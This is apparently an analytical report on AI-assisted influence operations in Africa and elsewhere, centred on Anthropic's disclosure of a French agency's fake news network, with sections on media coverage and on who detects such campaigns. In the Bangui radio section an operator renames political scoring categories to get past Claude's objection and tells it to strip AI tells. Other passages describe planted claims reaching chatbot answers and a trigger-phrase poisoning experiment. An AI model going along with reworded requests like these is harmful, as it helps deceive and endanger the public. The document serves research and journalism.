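| Of those, flagged or contradicted it | 60% | 20% |

One question was whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye. GDI says it had not. Claude attributed the claim to the Russian defence ministry and added that it could find no independent confirmation. Mistral's eight answers to the question ranged from saying there was no evidence to stating the capture as fact.

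The 70 per cent figure sounds worse than it is, because it includes answers like Claude's, which repeated the claim with a warning. Answers that presented the claim as true made up about 20 per cent of all 128 for Claude and 34 per cent for Mistral, which is still a lot of false statements.

GDI also tested a remedy, excluding a list of 191 sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 matched answers without the list, and for only one with it. But about as many answers agreed with the claim either way (10 and 13 of the 34, too few to show a difference), perhaps because the same claims were available on sites not on the list. GDI has long supplied advertisers with exclusion lists, so it deserves some credit for publishing a result that does little to support their use.

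An earlier test had much less alarming results. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) asked four chatbots in Britain and Switzerland 13 questions based on Kremlin-linked claims, repeating them to get 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5 per cent, supported the false claim. Eight per cent of the answers cited the Pravda network, a group of Kremlin-linked websites, and nearly all of these citations followed very specific questions about matters that mainstream media had not covered.

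The gap between 5 per cent and GDI's figures is largely due to differences in test design. Alyukov and colleagues included widely debunked claims, which chatbots handle well, whereas GDI chose poorly covered topics. The tests also used different models and scoring. Both suggest that the danger is concentrated in subjects that reliable reporters have neglected.

The two tests show that obscure websites can get their claims into chatbots' answers. Neither test involved GTG-54002's sites, so they can't establish whether those sites ever did.

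Articles can also end up in the text developers use to train new models. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training, contains material from the Pravda network and other propaganda operations. In some cases, a major open-weight model, which anyone can download, could reproduce the material almost word for word. DFRLab also cites an experiment by Anthropic and two British institutes in which as few as 250 malicious documents compromised a model. That figure isn't comparable to the 318 articles on the DRC, because the documents in the experiment trained models to produce gibberish after a secret trigger phrase, which is very different from changing what a model tells people about Rwanda.

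A researcher could look up the sample domains in Common Crawl's public index to see whether the archive contains the fake sites. She could also ask several chatbots about the more obscure stories in the 318 articles and see which sources the chatbots cite. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published results from either test.

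## How did Global Voices and other media present the case?

Anthropic's report is 154 pages long, according to Al-Monitor's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), an Agence France-Presse (AFP) story. Few people will read all of it, so most who know about the fake news network probably heard of it from a journalist who picked a few of the report's many cases. Global Voices published a separate article on the Congolese case.

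### Global Voices

Global Voices is a multilingual citizen media network that carries no advertising. Volunteers write much of its material, and its money comes from foundations, donors and services it sells. It refuses to publish articles, translations or illustrations that come entirely or mainly from generative AI.

Global Voices chooses one urgent theme each month and covers it from all its regions under the name Spotlight. According to Global Voices' *Anatomy of a coverage* (2026), the idea grew out of a wish to slow down when news cycles move faster than people can understand events. The April 2026 theme was AI in "global majority countries", the network's preferred term for roughly what others call the Global South. July's was statelessness, and October's was "Big Tech and Authoritarianism".

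Jean Sovon's article on Congo came out in French on 19 October, more than five weeks after Anthropic's report. Advox, the network's digital rights section, lists the English version as "Anthropic exposes AI operation that DRC journalists never knew existed". The listing does not connect the article to the Spotlight, so it may be ordinary coverage from the same month. Sovon had written for Advox about encryption in West Africa and about how few Africans have access to AI.

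The headline's claim is plausible, though nobody can ask every journalist in the DRC. Congolese newsrooms do look for fakes. In July 2026 a doctored photo of Miguel Masaisai, who was cycling for peace, went viral on Facebook. It appeared to show him riding in a truck, and people used it to accuse him of cheating. Radio Okapi's *Pedals for peace* (2026) reports that the fact-checking programme Les Faits sont Sacrés examined the image and found that somebody had manipulated it with AI. The photo was easy to notice because it had already spread widely. If journalists who do this kind of work had never come across the 70 sites, the most likely reason is that hardly anyone around them was sharing the articles.

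The summary of Sovon's article on Tolerance.ca gives the subjects of the Congolese articles but not which side they took. This omission is significant in a country at war because people will guess which side it was. Someone in Goma who hears about fake news sites and Rwanda may well assume that Rwanda was behind them, although most of the articles supported the Congolese government.

### Does "authoritarianism" fit the case?

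An authoritarian government keeps power by controlling or silencing its opponents. Pairing the word "authoritarian" with Big Tech can mean that such governments use technology companies' products to control people, or that the companies themselves have too much power and answer to nobody.

Olga Solovyeva's 2023 essay for Global Voices Advox, reposted on humanrightsdefenders.blog, argues that technology companies must accept political accountability for their actions, particularly under authoritarian regimes. *A decade of digital rights* (Fleck, 2025), also published by Global Voices, covers a report that found many of these companies continuing "business as usual" as authoritarianism rises.

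In October 2026 Advox also published an article about Palestine whose title refers to "Big Tech authoritarianism". Easy Mandarin News' *Palestine Is Already Living Under Big Tech's Authoritarianism* (2026), a simplified version for learners of Chinese, says that Israel manages Palestinians with facial recognition, phone data and internet shutdowns, and that it pays for large amounts of web content, hoping to change what chatbots say about Gaza. That sounds a little like the French agency's articles, which the operators wrote to rank in search results, except that the Palestine article names the state that is paying.

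The best match for the frame in Anthropic's report is a surveillance case from military-ruled Mali. A technology consultant in Bamako, the capital, worked with the state intelligence service and used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to build a system called Lakana 360. It could monitor roughly 25 million SIM cards on the country's mobile network, according to Digital Journal's *Weapons, spyware and AI scams* (2026), which carries the same AFP story.

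Mali has about 25 million people, but the system didn't necessarily cover all of them, because many people own two SIM cards and small children have none. The figure is also for the system's capacity, which the intelligence service may never have fully used. Even so, the state was acquiring the means to watch most of its population.

The consultant was a hired specialist, much as LKM Company is a hired agency, so a private intermediary doesn't rule out an authoritarian purpose. The two cases differ because Anthropic could tell whom the consultant was working for, and because the system gave this client power over people without their consent. Readers can close a news site they distrust, but a Malian would have to give up their phone to avoid Lakana 360.

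It is harder to say whether the Kenyan case fits this frame. Anthropic describes an operator there who worked on the government's side. Kenya holds competitive elections, but Privacy International's *Global Report on the Authoritarian use of Technology*, from October 2026, argues that democracies also use technology in ways that erode human rights. The frame would fit if officials had directed or paid for the operator's work, especially if the aim was to intimidate critics. It would fit badly if the operator was a party loyalist or hoped for a government contract. People defend governments for many reasons, and their messages look much the same whatever the reason.

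The Kenyan case fits the frame better than the Congolese one only in that its politics and audience belong to one country, whose government could use the case against its critics.

On present evidence, the Congolese case fits the term "authoritarianism" worst of the three. Suppose one of the fake sites carried an article praising the government in Kinshasa for a mineral deal. If the information ministry paid for it, the state was secretly deceiving its own citizens, and the term would be fair. If a mining investor paid for it to push up a share price, it would be closer to fraud. The article could be identical in both cases, and nobody outside the agency knows who the client was, or whether there was one.

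The rest of the network's output, which was most of it, fits even less well with the idea that a government wanted to control the Congolese. It included two rival newspapers in Brazil, which would have no obvious use for that purpose.

YAC News describes the deception as a trade, which is a better frame for this case. It advises readers to "follow the money to those commissioning the deception", which doesn't require deciding in advance whether the buyer is a president or a mining company. This frame can also include authoritarian governments, since YAC News lists juntas among the customers and beneficiaries.

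Even in Mali, the frame suits surveillance better than propaganda. A single label for "Africa" would hide the difference between Mali and Ethiopia. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) describes Mali's information environment as fragmented, with several competing actors and weak gatekeepers, whereas in Ethiopia online influence can become part of a more organised, state-led strategy.

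Schroeder and colleagues also distinguish AI swarms from two less advanced methods, content that people produce with AI's help and centrally managed networks of fake personas. In a swarm, groups of AI agents coordinate and adapt their own campaigns. They see no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. The French agency's network seems to combine the two less advanced methods. Headlines about AI and authoritarianism can easily suggest something more advanced than this case, in which an agency ordered rewrites for its websites.

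The frame's other meaning, unaccountable corporate power, is more useful here. Only Anthropic holds the prompts, and it decided what the public would learn about them. But this criticism concerns the company that exposed the network, and it would apply equally if the client turned out to be a democratic government.

### What other outlets put first

Most general news coverage began with governments and spying. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) appeared on the day of Anthropic's report and opened with surveillance linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran. A day later, AFP described the Malian system first. Reuters put weapons, spying and cyber operations in its headline, and a Mexican report by Rojas led with espionage and weapons.

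African and other regional outlets chose different leads. RFI's story, which PressAfrik carried, covered propaganda campaigns and mass surveillance in several African countries and named the DRC first. Bella's *L'IA Claude d'Anthropic détournée pour des opérations d'influence dans cinq pays africains* (2026) also began with the DRC, followed by the Central African Republic, Kenya and Sudan. The Palestinian news agency Safa's *"أنثروبيك": كلود ساهم في المراقبة الجماعية والتضليل السياسي في أفريقيا* (2026) led with mass surveillance and political disinformation in Africa and put Mali first. Euronews' *Russia used Claude AI for espionage, disinformation and drone swarms* (2026) led with Russia. In Brazil, Batista asked in the headline whether somebody was manipulating politics before the elections.

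| Outlet | Date in 2026 | What came first |
|---|---|---|
| Axios | 10 September | Government spying |
| AFP, in Digital Journal | 11 September | Weapons, spyware and scams, starting with Mali |
| RFI, in PressAfrik | September | Influence operations in several African countries |
| Africa Presse (Bella) | 13 September | Influence operations in five African countries, starting with the DRC |
| Safa | 14 September | Surveillance and disinformation in Africa, starting with Mali |
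| Euronews | 16 September | Russian espionage, disinformation and drones |
| BIT magazine (Batista) | 28 September | The Brazilian elections |
| Global Voices (Sovon) | 19 October | Congolese journalists who had not known of the network |

Most of this is ordinary local-angle reporting, and there's nothing wrong with it. The fake network also adapted stories for different regions, but it hid that one operator was behind every version. A Brazilian reader of BIT magazine can see who wrote the article and that the claims come from Anthropic, and can look up Africa Presse's account of the same story.

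Another reason the Congolese case rarely came first in international coverage may be that it lacked a well-known culprit. Editors could write "Russia used Claude", but for the DRC they could say only that a little-known French advertising agency may have worked for an unidentified client. This is only a guess about how editors chose, but if it's right, the cases with the weakest evidence about who was responsible also get the least attention from journalists who might find out more.

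Specialists followed a similar pattern. Three researchers from Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that investigates digital threats to civil society, analysed Anthropic's report for the website Just Security on 12 October. They discussed the surveillance cases, some of which involved dissidents living abroad, according to *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026). The group specialises in such surveillance, and these cases had identifiable victims. Every case they discussed came from Anthropic's report, so their analysis adds expert judgement about what companies should do but does not independently confirm the facts.

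None of the headlines in the table mentions the French agency or the slant in favour of the Congolese government, though some of the articles, such as RFI's, do mention the agency. Anyone who saw only the headlines, as many people do on a phone, would have learned that something happened in Africa with an American AI model, but not that the company accused of doing it was in France.

The Global Voices headline is also the only one of the eight to mention people from the DRC. The others name governments, countries, Claude or Anthropic. The clearest advantage of Sovon's angle is that it raises the question of what people in the DRC knew, which Anthropic could not answer in its report.

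The outlets also gave Anthropic and its model different roles. AFP's headline has Anthropic exposing the misuse of Claude, which is close to how the company presents itself. Bella calls the report *accablant* (damning), but the word *détournée* in its headline means that others diverted the tool from its proper use. Safa's headline is harsher, saying that Claude "contributed" to surveillance and disinformation. All of these descriptions are defensible, since Anthropic disclosed the cases and its product helped produce the material, but a headline that includes only one of these facts gives the company too much or too little credit.

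Batista's headline credits Anthropic with taking down the operation, but the article attributes that claim to the company. The verb *derrubou* ("took down") is too strong if readers take it to mean that the websites disappeared, because the ban only cut off the operators' access to Claude.

### What Kigali and Kinshasa could make of it

Accusations of paid propaganda were already part of the argument between Rwanda and DR Congo. On 25 November 2026 The New Times, a Kigali newspaper that generally supports the Rwandan government, published an article by Edwin Musoni, available as allAfrica's *Congo-Kinshasa* (2026). Musoni writes that for three decades a campaign from "sections of the DR Congo" has blamed Rwanda for the war and denied that the FDLR militia is still a threat. According to its title, the article explains how the FDLR and Kinshasa finance, coordinate and export the campaign.

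That is a newspaper's view, not a statement by the Rwandan government. Still, it shows how somebody in Kigali could use the Anthropic case. A French agency secretly published articles that mostly took Kinshasa's side, which looks like exported propaganda. But the case doesn't provide evidence of the financing, the part of Musoni's accusation that is hardest to prove. Anthropic could not confirm a client, and a network that began in mid-2025 reveals little about the previous thirty years.

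Officials in Kinshasa could cite the same report in their own defence, because Anthropic found no evidence that any government directed the network, but this lack of evidence does not prove that they were uninvolved.

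## Why did a US company find the network, and who else finds such operations in Africa?

Anthropic found the fake news network because its operators used Claude to write. The work for about 70 sites came from one account, and only Anthropic could see the activity in it. If the operators had run an open-weight model on their own computers, Anthropic would have had no account activity to investigate, and someone else would have had to notice the sites.

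Other people also find such operations in Africa, sometimes with little more than a web browser. Some work in African countries, but many of the best-known investigations come from Europe and the United States.

### Who can see what

Three organisations investigated a Russian campaign nicknamed "No Bell", and each could see a different part of it.

Meta, the US company that owns Facebook, came first. Its *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes removing 37 Facebook accounts and 29 Pages that posed as grassroots news sources in countries including Angola, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa. About 30,000 accounts followed at least one of the Pages. A social media company can check who manages a Page and who pays for its advertising. The operators spent around $7,000 on ads, mostly in euros and US dollars, which are unusual currencies for a local news page in Ghana to use. But Meta can't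 see how the operators plan and write their posts, and it concedes that its efforts "are limited by our visibility".

Meta passed what it knew to OpenAI, the US company that develops ChatGPT. OpenAI could read the prompts, and its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user who mostly wrote in English but sometimes pasted in Russian instructions from someone they called their manager. The user asked for an article proposing Angola's president for the Nobel Peace Prize and told ChatGPT that its purpose, which readers could not have learned from the published article, was to antagonise Donald Trump's team.

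A developer can see plans that operators may never carry out. In a separate case, OpenAI found a user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, who was preparing sales proposals for covert campaigns in Africa. One prompt was about an information campaign on the DRC. The most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no activity on the ground that matched the proposals, so it is unclear whether anyone bought them.

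Code for Africa, a data journalism organisation that works across the continent, investigated the articles that "No Bell" had placed in real newspapers. Many carried the name of Dr Manuel Godsin, supposedly a scholar with degrees from two Norwegian universities. OpenAI had found his byline on 53 articles. Code for Africa confirmed 42 of them and found that they had appeared 77 times on at least 27 websites in eight countries, according to its account in Vanguard's *AI 'expert' exposed* (2026). (ADF gives counts of 38 and 73.) Its analysts ran Godsin's photo through an image search, which led to a man in St Petersburg. When they asked the University of Oslo about his master's degree, it said it had no such programme and no record of him.

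Code for Africa also knew the local press. Of the 77 publications, 45 were on platforms associated with Independent Media, a South African group where Code for Africa had exposed another invented journalist in 2022. An investigator in California might not have known that history. Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, took down Godsin's articles after Code for Africa contacted it.

### The Congolese articles, stage by stage

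The same division applies to the French agency's network.

| Stage | Who could see it | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|
| A client, if there was one, orders coverage | The client and the agency | Nothing |
| The operators write the articles | Anthropic | Its description of the prompts |
| The sites go online | The registrar and the hosting company | The sites, their registration dates and the shared identifier |
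| Accounts on X share the articles | X | Posts, profile photos and the month each account joined |
| People read the articles or repeat them | Whoever runs the sites, and the people around the readers | Hardly anything |

Anthropic had a great advantage because it could observe the operation at the writing stage. A reader in Kinshasa might come across one Congolese site but would have no reason to compare it with a Portuguese-language site about Brazilian politics, whereas Anthropic could connect both to the same customer. Anyone else would find it hard to get that information, whatever their budget.

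X could have found the network through its accounts on the platform. The company holds records on all of them and can search for patterns such as a sudden burst of new accounts. X has made no known public statement about these accounts, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it noticed them before Anthropic did, or at all.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes another network run from Europe, by operators in France and Spain, which targeted the DRC and seven other countries. Its 24 Facebook Pages had about 184,200 followers in total, and the operators spent around $21,400 on ads. Meta traced the work to freelancers who were probably acting for Russian individuals. Nothing connects them to LKM Company, and Meta doesn't say how many followers were Congolese. Meta got closer to identifying a customer than Anthropic did, perhaps because the operators had to pay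 Meta for ads.

The articles were public, so a Congolese reporter who noticed two almost identical stories could have searched for a third and then checked the public records. DFRLab, a US research group, exposed fake sites elsewhere in the region. In July 2024, it reported that fake Cameroonian outlets were spreading AI-generated voiceovers with pro-Russian and anti-French messages.

Local knowledge can provide a reason to look, which is the hard part of finding such a network. Journalists in Kinshasa may wonder why they have never met a prolific colleague who apparently covers the same ministries. A native Lingala speaker may spot a phrase that no Congolese person would use, although Anthropic does not say whether the network's 20 or so languages included any spoken mainly in Africa. Such clues only help if someone with that knowledge sees the article, and few real people seem to have read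 these articles.

### The radio station in Bangui

A developer can have evidence of an operation without recognising it, as appears to have happened with one in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, across the DRC's northern border.

A Russian-speaking operator there used Claude every day to produce material for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcasts on 98.9 FM. The Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, created and funded the station in 2017, according to All Eyes on Wagner's *Manufacturing enemies* (2026). The operator told Claude to put pro-Russian and anti-French talking points into the stories and to remove stylistic habits that might reveal the use of AI, and listeners heard what sounded like the work of local journalists.

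Claude also did much of the station's office work. Anthropic found employment contracts that required staff to be loyal to the country's president and to "Russia and its contingent". The operator asked Claude to score staff articles and say which employees to keep. When Claude pointed out that the scoring was political, the operator gave the categories neutral names and continued. The operator also kept files on opposition politicians and forged gendarmerie and defence ministry documents. When the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, Claude refused. The operator then attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

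All of this happened on Anthropic's own service, but the company says it first identified the operation after a tip from INPACT and its project All Eyes on Wagner, European investigators who specialise in Russian operations. The requests may well have looked harmless one at a time, since radio stations everywhere need scripts, contracts and job descriptions. Recognising why a script for this station matters takes outside knowledge.

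Anthropic says it found seven of the nine influence operations in the report through its own investigations or automated detection. The other two, both in Africa, began with tips, one from All Eyes on Wagner and one from OpenAI about the operator in Kenya. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic found the Congolese material itself. But a company in San Francisco could plausibly need more help in countries where it has fewer customers and less local expertise.

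The station could do harm. On 29 May 2024 it published a photo of Joseph Figueira, a Belgian-Portuguese consultant for a US non-profit organisation, and called him an American spy. Regional media then published more accusations. All Eyes on Wagner says that 1,400 leaked pages from Politology, formerly Wagner's influence branch and now under Russian foreign intelligence, contradict the spying claim. The Continent, an African newspaper, obtained the documents and shared them with other media.

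Another source was a Central African journalist named Yalike, who had worked for the propagandists. In Forbidden Stories' *In the Central African Republic, a former propagandist lifts the veil*, he describes cash payments, intermediaries who stayed out of sight, and brutal intimidation. After an encounter with a police commissioner he went into hiding, and he later fled the country. A witness like him can explain who gave the orders and who handed over the money. The case against LKM lacks this evidence, and no such witness from the agency has come forward.

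### The accounts that defended Dan Gertler

The closest Congolese precedent comes from London-based Global Witness and concerns Dan Gertler, an Israeli businessman. The United States sanctioned him in 2017 over what it called corrupt mining and oil deals in the DRC. Gertler denies wrongdoing.

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on a private arbitration between Gertler and two former investors. At least ten Congolese news sites then published articles saying that the decision cleared him of corruption in the DRC. Three had the same wording. According to Global Witness' *Network of Bot-Like Accounts Supporting Sanctioned Mining Billionaire* (2025), that claim was misleading, because the arbitrator was settling a dispute between business partners. He found no compelling evidence that certain payments were bribes, but did not consider other payments that US authorities had described as bribes.

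The investigators then examined replies to a post on X that called for an end to the sanctions. Forty accounts had posted similar replies in support. All of the accounts were created in February 2025 and had been active on the same dates. Only one profile showed an identifiable person, and the picture came from a fashion brand's website. X hides most of the letters in an account's email address, but the visible ones showed that each address started with the first two letters of the account's name.

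The email addresses would prove little by themselves, since many people use their own name in an address. The shared dates are much harder to explain by chance. Later on 16 July, the day of the post, all 40 accounts also replied to Jimmy Kande, who directs a group that protects African whistleblowers, with insults such as "you're just a shadow". Forty strangers would be very unlikely to join the same two conversations on one day.

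Global Witness did not establish who ran the accounts. Gertler's spokesperson denied that his team had organised any media campaign and said the coverage was the independent work of Congolese journalists. Global Witness again had a stake in the argument, since it belongs to a coalition that campaigns against Gertler's deals, but it found the pattern without access to anyone's private records.

Kande had noticed the campaign months earlier. The accounts attacked him because he had complained on X about a "digital army" of false experts and friendly media that was distorting the arbitration. There is no sign of a connection with the account in Anthropic's report that used those words about itself. openDemocracy's *‘Bots’ spread disinformation campaign over sanctioned mining tycoon* describes Kande's organisation, PPLAAF, as a Senegalese non-profit. So someone at an African organisation recognised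 the campaign while it was under way, and researchers from London documented it in November.

### The accounts that praised Paul Kagame

Outsiders also reported on the Rwandan side of the conflict before the AI developer did. In May 2024, Paris-based Forbidden Stories and its partners published "Rwanda Classified", a series on President Paul Kagame's government. Among other things, the reporters identified Rwandan soldiers who had died in the DRC, although Rwanda denied giving M23 military support there. The project continued the work of the exiled Rwandan journalist Samuel Baker Byansi, whose colleague John Williams Ntwali had died in a suspicious car accident. According to The Elephant, a Kenyan publication, the team consisted of 50 journalists from 17 media organisations in 11 countries.

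Accounts on X immediately began attacking the series. *Old Despots, New Tricks* (Wack, Linvill and Warren, 2024), a study from Clemson University in South Carolina, traced much of the attack to a network aligned with Rwanda's ruling party. The study identified 464 accounts with more than 650,000 posts.

Morgan Wack explained the method to Hervada (2025), in *Rwanda Classified*, a follow-up by Forbidden Stories. Most posts consisted of one or two sentences followed by a hashtag. Hundreds of posts might make the same point in slightly different words, while others were identical and appeared almost simultaneously. Some users had forgotten to delete ChatGPT's introductory line. In the days after the series came out, the 464 accounts posted 44 per cent of all #RwandaClassified tweets. Wack thinks the aim was to discredit the reporting and make it harder to find.

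The Clemson study appeared in June, and Africa Confidential reported before Rwanda's July election that nobody had acted against the accounts. OpenAI announced bans in October, and its *Rwandan election content* (2024) credits the Clemson researchers with the initial lead. Following that lead, the company found ChatGPT users in Rwanda generating batches of comments in English, French and Kinyarwanda. Every post it traced had received fewer than ten likes, replies or shares, although some of the hashtags reached the top ten on X in Rwanda with help from other accounts.

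The bans didn't end the campaign. By February 2025, weeks after M23 took Goma, accounts from the network were calling for sanctions on the DRC. Hervada found that one of them posted 40 tweets on the subject in 11 minutes. Its profile picture was an altered photo of an Algerian actress. Other posts began with a stray number, as if someone had copied them from a list.

This history makes Anthropic's role in the Congolese case look less unusual. Foreigners investigated both earlier networks, and they also had to rely on people from the region, such as Kande and Byansi, who understood the story before they did.

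African journalists have also led investigations. Philip Obaji, a Nigerian reporter, worked with Al Jazeera to expose more than 200 articles published across Africa under the names of people who were dead or had never existed. According to the American University in Bulgaria's *Africa's Ghost Reporters* (2025), file data, WhatsApp messages and payments linked the articles to Wagner. Reporters usually get private WhatsApp messages from people who trust them, so local contacts are an advantage.

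### What Congolese investigators have to work with

The DRC has people who can do much of this work. Congolese journalists founded the fact-checking site Congo Check in 2018, and it was soon checking rumours about the Ebola epidemic in the east. Another site, Balobaki Check, takes its name from the Lingala for "they said". Radio Okapi has its own fact-checking programme, which identified the photo of the cyclist as doctored.

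Fact-checkers mostly ask whether a claim is true, which is little help against slanted versions of real events. To expose the French agency's network, they would have had to investigate who owned the sites, which takes different skills and often more time. Code for Africa's work on Godsin shows that African organisations have those skills. They cannot read the prompts in a Claude account, a limit they share with university researchers in South Carolina.

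A lack of money is a more serious obstacle. *Beyond Bots*, by the Nigerian journalism organisation CJID, describes middlemen who offer ready-made articles to struggling African outlets, many of which lack the resources to check them. Sbu Ngalwa of The African Editors Forum told Vanguard that newsrooms have become "smaller, hollowed-out and high-pressure". A small fact-checking team would struggle to keep up with even one project that had the $600,000 budget Rybar's salesman had in mind.

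The United States made this worse in 2025, when it froze most foreign aid in January and then closed its aid agency, USAID. Reporters Without Borders, citing a USAID factsheet, said the agency had supported 6,200 journalists and 707 independent news outlets worldwide in 2023. These totals don't show how much Congolese fact-checkers lost, but groups that rely on foreign donors could suddenly lose staff for reasons unrelated to the quality of their work.

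Access to data is uneven too. X ended free access for researchers in 2023, so collecting hundreds of thousands of posts can now be too expensive for a small organisation. The European Union gives qualified researchers a legal route to platform data, but only for studying risks within the EU. Meta lets vetted researchers examine material from networks it has removed, which helps with Facebook, but the French agency's accounts were on X.

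Language limits both local and foreign investigators. A Congolese team would understand the articles in French, and probably any in Lingala or Swahili, better than most people at a US company. But it would be less likely to have someone who could read the sites for Brazil, and an investigator would discover the opposite slants by comparing the versions. A developer can translate the articles easily, but a correct translation doesn't explain why a particular mining deal is controversial in South Kivu.

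Investigating can also be dangerous. When Global Witness asked Congolese sites about their articles on Gertler, one of them, Scoop RDC, published the entire email along with a staff member's photo and contact details. Several other outlets also published the photo. Scoop RDC supplied an open letter, signed by people from 17 other outlets, that called the questions a "blatant attempt at intimidation". A reporter living in Kinshasa would have more to fear from such exposure than an organisation based in London.

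Threats can be much worse in neighbouring countries. A reporter who covers the Central African Republic told GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, that a human trafficker linked to Wagner had threatened to silence him. Sources there are often afraid to speak even anonymously, and he estimated that an investigation there takes five times as much work as one in a peaceful country.

These obstacles also make it harder to tell why a network of fake sites might go unreported by Congolese newsrooms. Perhaps nobody noticed it, or someone did but may have lacked the time to investigate or decided that the story wasn't worth the risk.

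### Would a state regulator expose its own side?

A public body could have powers that journalists lack, such as the authority to demand records from companies. The constitution makes the Congolese media regulator, the Conseil supérieur de l'audiovisuel et de la communication (CSAC), responsible for protecting press freedom and ensuring fair access to official media.

The recent record of the CSAC, the Congolese media regulator, suggests that it is not very independent of the government. In June 2025, when the government was accusing Kabila of supporting M23, the CSAC banned the media for 90 days from covering his activities or interviewing members of his party. A regulator can have good reasons to act against incitement in wartime, but this ban made it hard for Congolese people to judge the accusations against Kabila, because the media couldn't report his reply.

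The legal tools are also risky for the people who would use them. The digital code, a March 2023 law, punishes starting or passing on false information about a person online with up to six months in prison. That September the police arrested Stanis Bujakera, who reported for the magazine Jeune Afrique and for Reuters, over an unsigned article that linked military intelligence to the killing of an opposition politician. Prosecutors accused him of forging the intelligence memo behind the article and charged him under the penal code and the digital code. He denied it and spent six months in jail.

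The code would probably have been of little use against the French agency. A slanted article about a mineral deal isn't necessarily false, and it may not be about any particular person. The operators were also in another country.

If an official at the CSAC had found the 318 articles, publishing the discovery would have told the country that a secret network was praising the government's position during a war. Rwanda would have used this at once. The official might also have worried that the client was somebody powerful in Kinshasa, though there is no evidence that it was. It is hard to imagine the regulator announcing such a finding unless the network had supported M23.

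Other countries have the same problem. France's Viginum looks for foreign interference, so it doesn't cover covert campaigns by the French government at home. In Pakistan, Meta removed accounts that posed as local journalists and activists in the province of Balochistan and praised the central government. Meta attributed them to the Pakistani military's public relations wing, a finding that a Pakistani regulator would have taken a considerable risk to publish.

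Governments have a motive to look for propaganda that helps their enemies. The Congolese government could investigate the accounts that praise Kagame, and the Rwandan government could investigate the sites that took Kinshasa's side. Either might find something true, but people in the other country would have good reason to distrust it unless the evidence was public.

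## What are the benefits and dangers of relying on AI developers to expose influence operations?

AI developers can sometimes catch an influence operation before it reaches the public, when journalists would have little chance of finding it. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. It linked the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean surveillance company. The operator had also prepared more than 255 fake social media personas, but Anthropic found no sign that anyone had used them.

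Developers can also read what operators write when they think nobody is watching, which someone who saw only the posts would have to guess. Anthropic linked the operator of another account in the same report, with high confidence, to officials of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts against the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement, and copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation to publish human rights reports written for the state. The operator also used Claude to write testimony about Sudan for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech should mention the UAE. An internal document described the network's "independence" as its "greatest strategic asset".

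The third advantage is that a developer can ban the operators and then tell the public. Anthropic could have banned the French agency LKM Company quietly, as companies routinely do with spammers. It says it published the case because it has a responsibility to disclose malicious misuse of its services. It also hopes to help other developers recognise similar patterns and to give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats.

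Publishing had a drawback, since it produced headlines that connected Claude with propaganda and spying. *AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the consultancy Forrester, makes a similar point in defence of AI companies. It argues that security firms reveal their own breaches only when they have to, yet some of the industry's experts dismiss AI developers' openness as marketing. Others treat it as a chance to learn.

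Anthropic may deserve little credit for exposing its own customer, because one advertising agency's account is worth very little to a company of its size. Naming the UAE, a rich state that invests heavily in AI, was a better test of its willingness to offend.

### Who chooses the cases?

Anthropic decides which operations the public hears about. It says that its cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. That is a sensible way to warn other companies about new methods, but it makes the report a poor guide to how common such operations are or where they come from.

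Social media companies had the same problem. *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting* (François and douek, 2021) describes the platforms' disclosures as records of the campaigns that companies chose to investigate and disclose under a particular policy. Nobody can work out trends from these records without knowing how many campaigns existed. A company may also label more cases as influence operations when it wants to look vigilant, or fewer when it wants to avoid attention.

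Companies' choices about which operations to act on can leave poorer countries worse protected. The Guardian's *The Facebook loophole that lets world leaders deceive and harass their citizens* (2021) drew on internal documents about more than 30 cases in 25 countries. Facebook had acted quickly on political manipulation that affected the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Poland, but slowly or not at all in many poor, small and non-Western countries. In Azerbaijan, one neglected case, the ruling party used thousands of fake accounts and pages to harass the opposition, according to Global Voices' *How Azerbaijan's government abused Facebook's loopholes* (2021). The public learned about this because Sophie Zhang, a data scientist whom Facebook had fired, wrote a memo on her last day that reached the press. Facebook's disclosures could not have revealed it because they left out the cases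 on which the company had failed to act.

Does Anthropic have a similar bias? These are the nine influence cases in its September report:

| Operation | Who was behind it, according to Anthropic | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| Radio scripts and forged documents | A Russian state influence organisation, through an operator in Bangui | Central African Republic |
| About 70 fake news sites | LKM Company in France, client unknown | United States, Brazil, France, DRC |
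| Election manipulation platform | A technology company in Turkey | Malaysia |
| Articles and broadcast texts | People working for Russian state media | Moldova, Latin America, Africa, English speakers worldwide |
| "Soft war" campaigns | Three Iranian state institutions | Iranians and audiences abroad |
| Invented news stories | One person in Bangladesh | Rural Bangladesh |
| Impersonation of an activist | Staff of an exiled Iranian opposition movement | Iranians at home and abroad |
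| Fake grassroots posts | An unidentified operator in Kenya | Kenya |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood | Officials of the UAE | Sudan debate, UN bodies, European politicians |

At least five of the nine operations in the table were aimed mainly at people in Africa or Asia, which differs from Facebook's record. The five include two small domestic operations in Kenya and Bangladesh, and few editors in New York would have noticed if those had been left out.

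The cases also don't seem limited to Washington's enemies. The Russian and Iranian states account for three. Others involve firms in NATO members France and Turkey, the government of a close US partner, and a movement opposed to the Iranian government.

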